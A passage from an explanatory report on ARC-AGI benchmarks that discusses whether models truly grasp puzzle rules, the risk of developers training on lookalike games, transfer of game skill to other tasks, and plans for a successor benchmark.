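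When the puzzles were given as pictures, the models' scores understated their grasp of the rules rather than overstating it. For example, o3 stated the intended rule in 40.0% of tasks but produced the right answer in only 29.2%. This is another reason to be careful with low scores.

*PotARCin*, from the same group, tests newer models by asking them to write each ARC-AGI-1 rule as a program, recognise examples that follow it, invent an example, repair a broken one, and work backwards from an output to an input. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84% to 89% of the original puzzles, but the five models in the study passed all five extra tests on only 21% to 58% of the tasks. On 50 newly written tasks, the figure was 1% to 8%.

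Those figures sound worse than they are, because a model has to pass all five extra tests. If failures were independent, a model that passed each test 90% of the time would pass all five only 59% of the time (0.9^5), and one that passed each test 60% of the time would score 8%. The researchers also ran most models at low reasoning effort and did not measure how often people pass all five tests. The more convincing finding is that models often contradicted a rule they had correctly written as a program, which a person who understood the rule would rarely do.

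*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) examined models' internal representations as well as their scores. It used 1,600 newly generated puzzles, 100 for each of ConceptARC's 16 ideas, with ten test grids per puzzle instead of the usual few. The best open-weight model got 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. The representations grouped puzzles by what happens to the objects, such as recolouring or moving them, even when the puzzles had quite different rules. They mostly did not group puzzles by the designers' ideas, such as "inside and outside", although a human annotator recognised the intended idea 97% of the time. The models had therefore learned real abstractions, but different ones from those the designers had in mind.

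These studies cover static puzzles, and shortcuts are harder to sustain in ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 4.7 once won the first level of a game with a false idea of how it worked, then got stuck on the second, where that idea failed. A model that finishes nearly every level in fewer actions than the human baseline, as Astra did, probably has a working understanding of most of the rules. It may still understand them differently from people, as Mondorf and colleagues' models did, which could matter if the rules changed in a way that is obvious only to someone who understands them as people do.

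### Practice on lookalike games

The assumption that the games are new to the model is weakest for the high scores of autumn 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* warns of "domain-specific overfitting", in which a developer trains a model on many synthetic games that resemble the benchmark. A model rewarded for winning such games could learn, without seeing a private game, to press each key once, watch which object moves, treat a shrinking bar as a time limit and look for shapes that should match. These habits would help in ls20 but might be of little use elsewhere.

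Private games stop a model from memorising solutions, and their different mechanics make narrow practice less useful. But developers can still train a model on features all the games share, such as the grid, the hidden goal and the series of levels that starts with an easy one. The semi-private games also carry a small risk of leaks, because ARC Prize has to send them to companies' servers. The fully private games avoid this risk. Tufa Labs' score of 72.56% on them shows that a system can do well without leaks, although Tufa had prepared its system for this type of game.

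ARC Prize wants its leaderboard to measure what Chollet calls developer-aware generalisation, which is success at tasks that are new to both the system and its developer. The benchmark could fully test this only at launch, because every developer has known since March 2026 what kind of game to expect. The low launch scores therefore come from a fairer test of how systems handle new tasks than the high scores that followed.

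Testers can sometimes check for prior knowledge directly. *LMGAME-BENCH* (2025) uses six well-known games, including the courtroom drama Ace Attorney, whose dialogue fans have published online. Among a group of models, those whose output was closer to the fan transcripts scored higher. This link disappeared when the testers hid the names, reworded the text and made the models reason about the evidence.

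Practice on lookalike games isn't necessarily a problem, since people who have played many puzzle games also learn new ones faster. The training would be real progress if it taught a model to explore and test ideas in general, but a high score would be weak evidence of any broader ability if the model learned only about lookalike games.

### Does skill at games carry over?

The study behind lmgame-Bench looked for such a connection in two ways. It first compared how eight models ranked on the games and on 20 established benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding, vision and language. The models were GPT-4o, o1, o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The measure was Spearman's rank correlation:

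$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *d* is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests, and *n* is the number of models. If two rankings of eight models differ only by a swap of two neighbours, ρ is 1 − 12/504, or about 0.98.

Model rankings in Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, agreed closely with those in mathematics and coding. Rankings in Tetris and the number game 2048 resembled those in word and pattern puzzles, and rankings in Ace Attorney resembled those in language tests. The researchers left out Super Mario Bros. because its scores varied too much from run to run.

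Eight models are too few for much confidence in these links. A correlation has to reach about 0.74 before chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. Five games and 20 benchmarks give 100 correlations, so about five would pass that threshold even if the games were unrelated to the benchmarks. The researchers also predicted each game's ranking from five categories of benchmark. This means fitting six numbers to eight models, so the good fit for Sokoban isn't surprising. A simpler explanation for positive correlations in general is that some models are stronger at nearly everything, as the newer o3 was compared with GPT-4o.

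The second part was an experiment, which is better evidence because it changes one thing and measures the effect. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by reinforcement learning on either a 6-by-6 version of Sokoban or a tiny version of Tetris, and then tested it on other tasks:

| Test | Before training | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 6 by 6 | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
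| Sokoban, 8 by 8 | 5.9 | 9.0 | 6.7 |
| Tetris, one type of piece | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks), in words | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld, as a two-dimensional layout | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| WebShop, a simulated online shop | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD, database questions | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

Training on one game improved performance on the other and on a shopping task that has no board. It had no effect on mathematics, and the score on database questions fell.

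Sokoban training more than tripled the model's Blocksworld score when the blocks appeared as a two-dimensional layout but made no difference when they were described in words. Better planning should have raised both scores, so much of the gain may have come from getting better at reading layouts. Similarly, the gain in WebShop could reflect practice at giving one valid action per turn rather than better decisions. Training a model on a trivial game with the same turn-by-turn format would help to separate these explanations. These results come from one small model and may not apply to much larger ones.

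OpenAI's launch table for Astra allows a rough comparison that includes ARC-AGI-3. The ARC-AGI-3 scores here are from the Standard harness:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% | 30.2% | 62.7% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 65.7% | 70.2% | 72.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 37.3% | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 30.0% | 64.6% |
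| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 73.2% | 97.6% |
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 78.5% | 70% | 100% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 60.9 | 63.1 | 61.2 |

The three models rank in the same order on ARC-AGI-3 as on the tests of computer use and terminal work, where an agent has to try things and respond to what happens. This is consistent with the tests measuring some shared ability. But Opus 5 comes last in hacking, which also involves trial and error, as it does in mathematics. With only three models, two unrelated tests have a one in six chance of producing the same order.

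The index in the last row, an average of many tests, rose by 0.3 points between Sol and Astra, while the ARC-AGI-3 score became eight times as high. Either the index fails to measure something important about Astra, or ARC-AGI-3 measures an ability that contributes little to most of the tests in the index. Either way, a jump on ARC-AGI-3 does not reliably indicate an equally large jump elsewhere.

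### Plans for a successor

ARC Prize hasn't described a successor in detail. After Astra's result, it wrote that it was exploring how to test for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and for open-ended innovation. On its mission page, the foundation describes open-ended innovation and discovery as something only humans can do.

That claim is harder to defend after 2026. At Astra's launch, OpenAI published a proof, made with the model's help, that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, down from the previous best limit of 240. ARC Prize could answer that people had chosen the question long before, and that open-ended innovation includes finding questions worth asking. A successor benchmark would have to test whether models can find such questions, and a program can't easily check the answers.

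Such a test would also be hard to reconcile with the series' principle that the tasks should be easy for ordinary people. Members of the public can learn a puzzle game in 20 minutes, but very few could improve an AI system or make a discovery. ARC Prize would have to find small, simple innovations that most people can manage, or replace its paid volunteers with experts who might need weeks for a single attempt.
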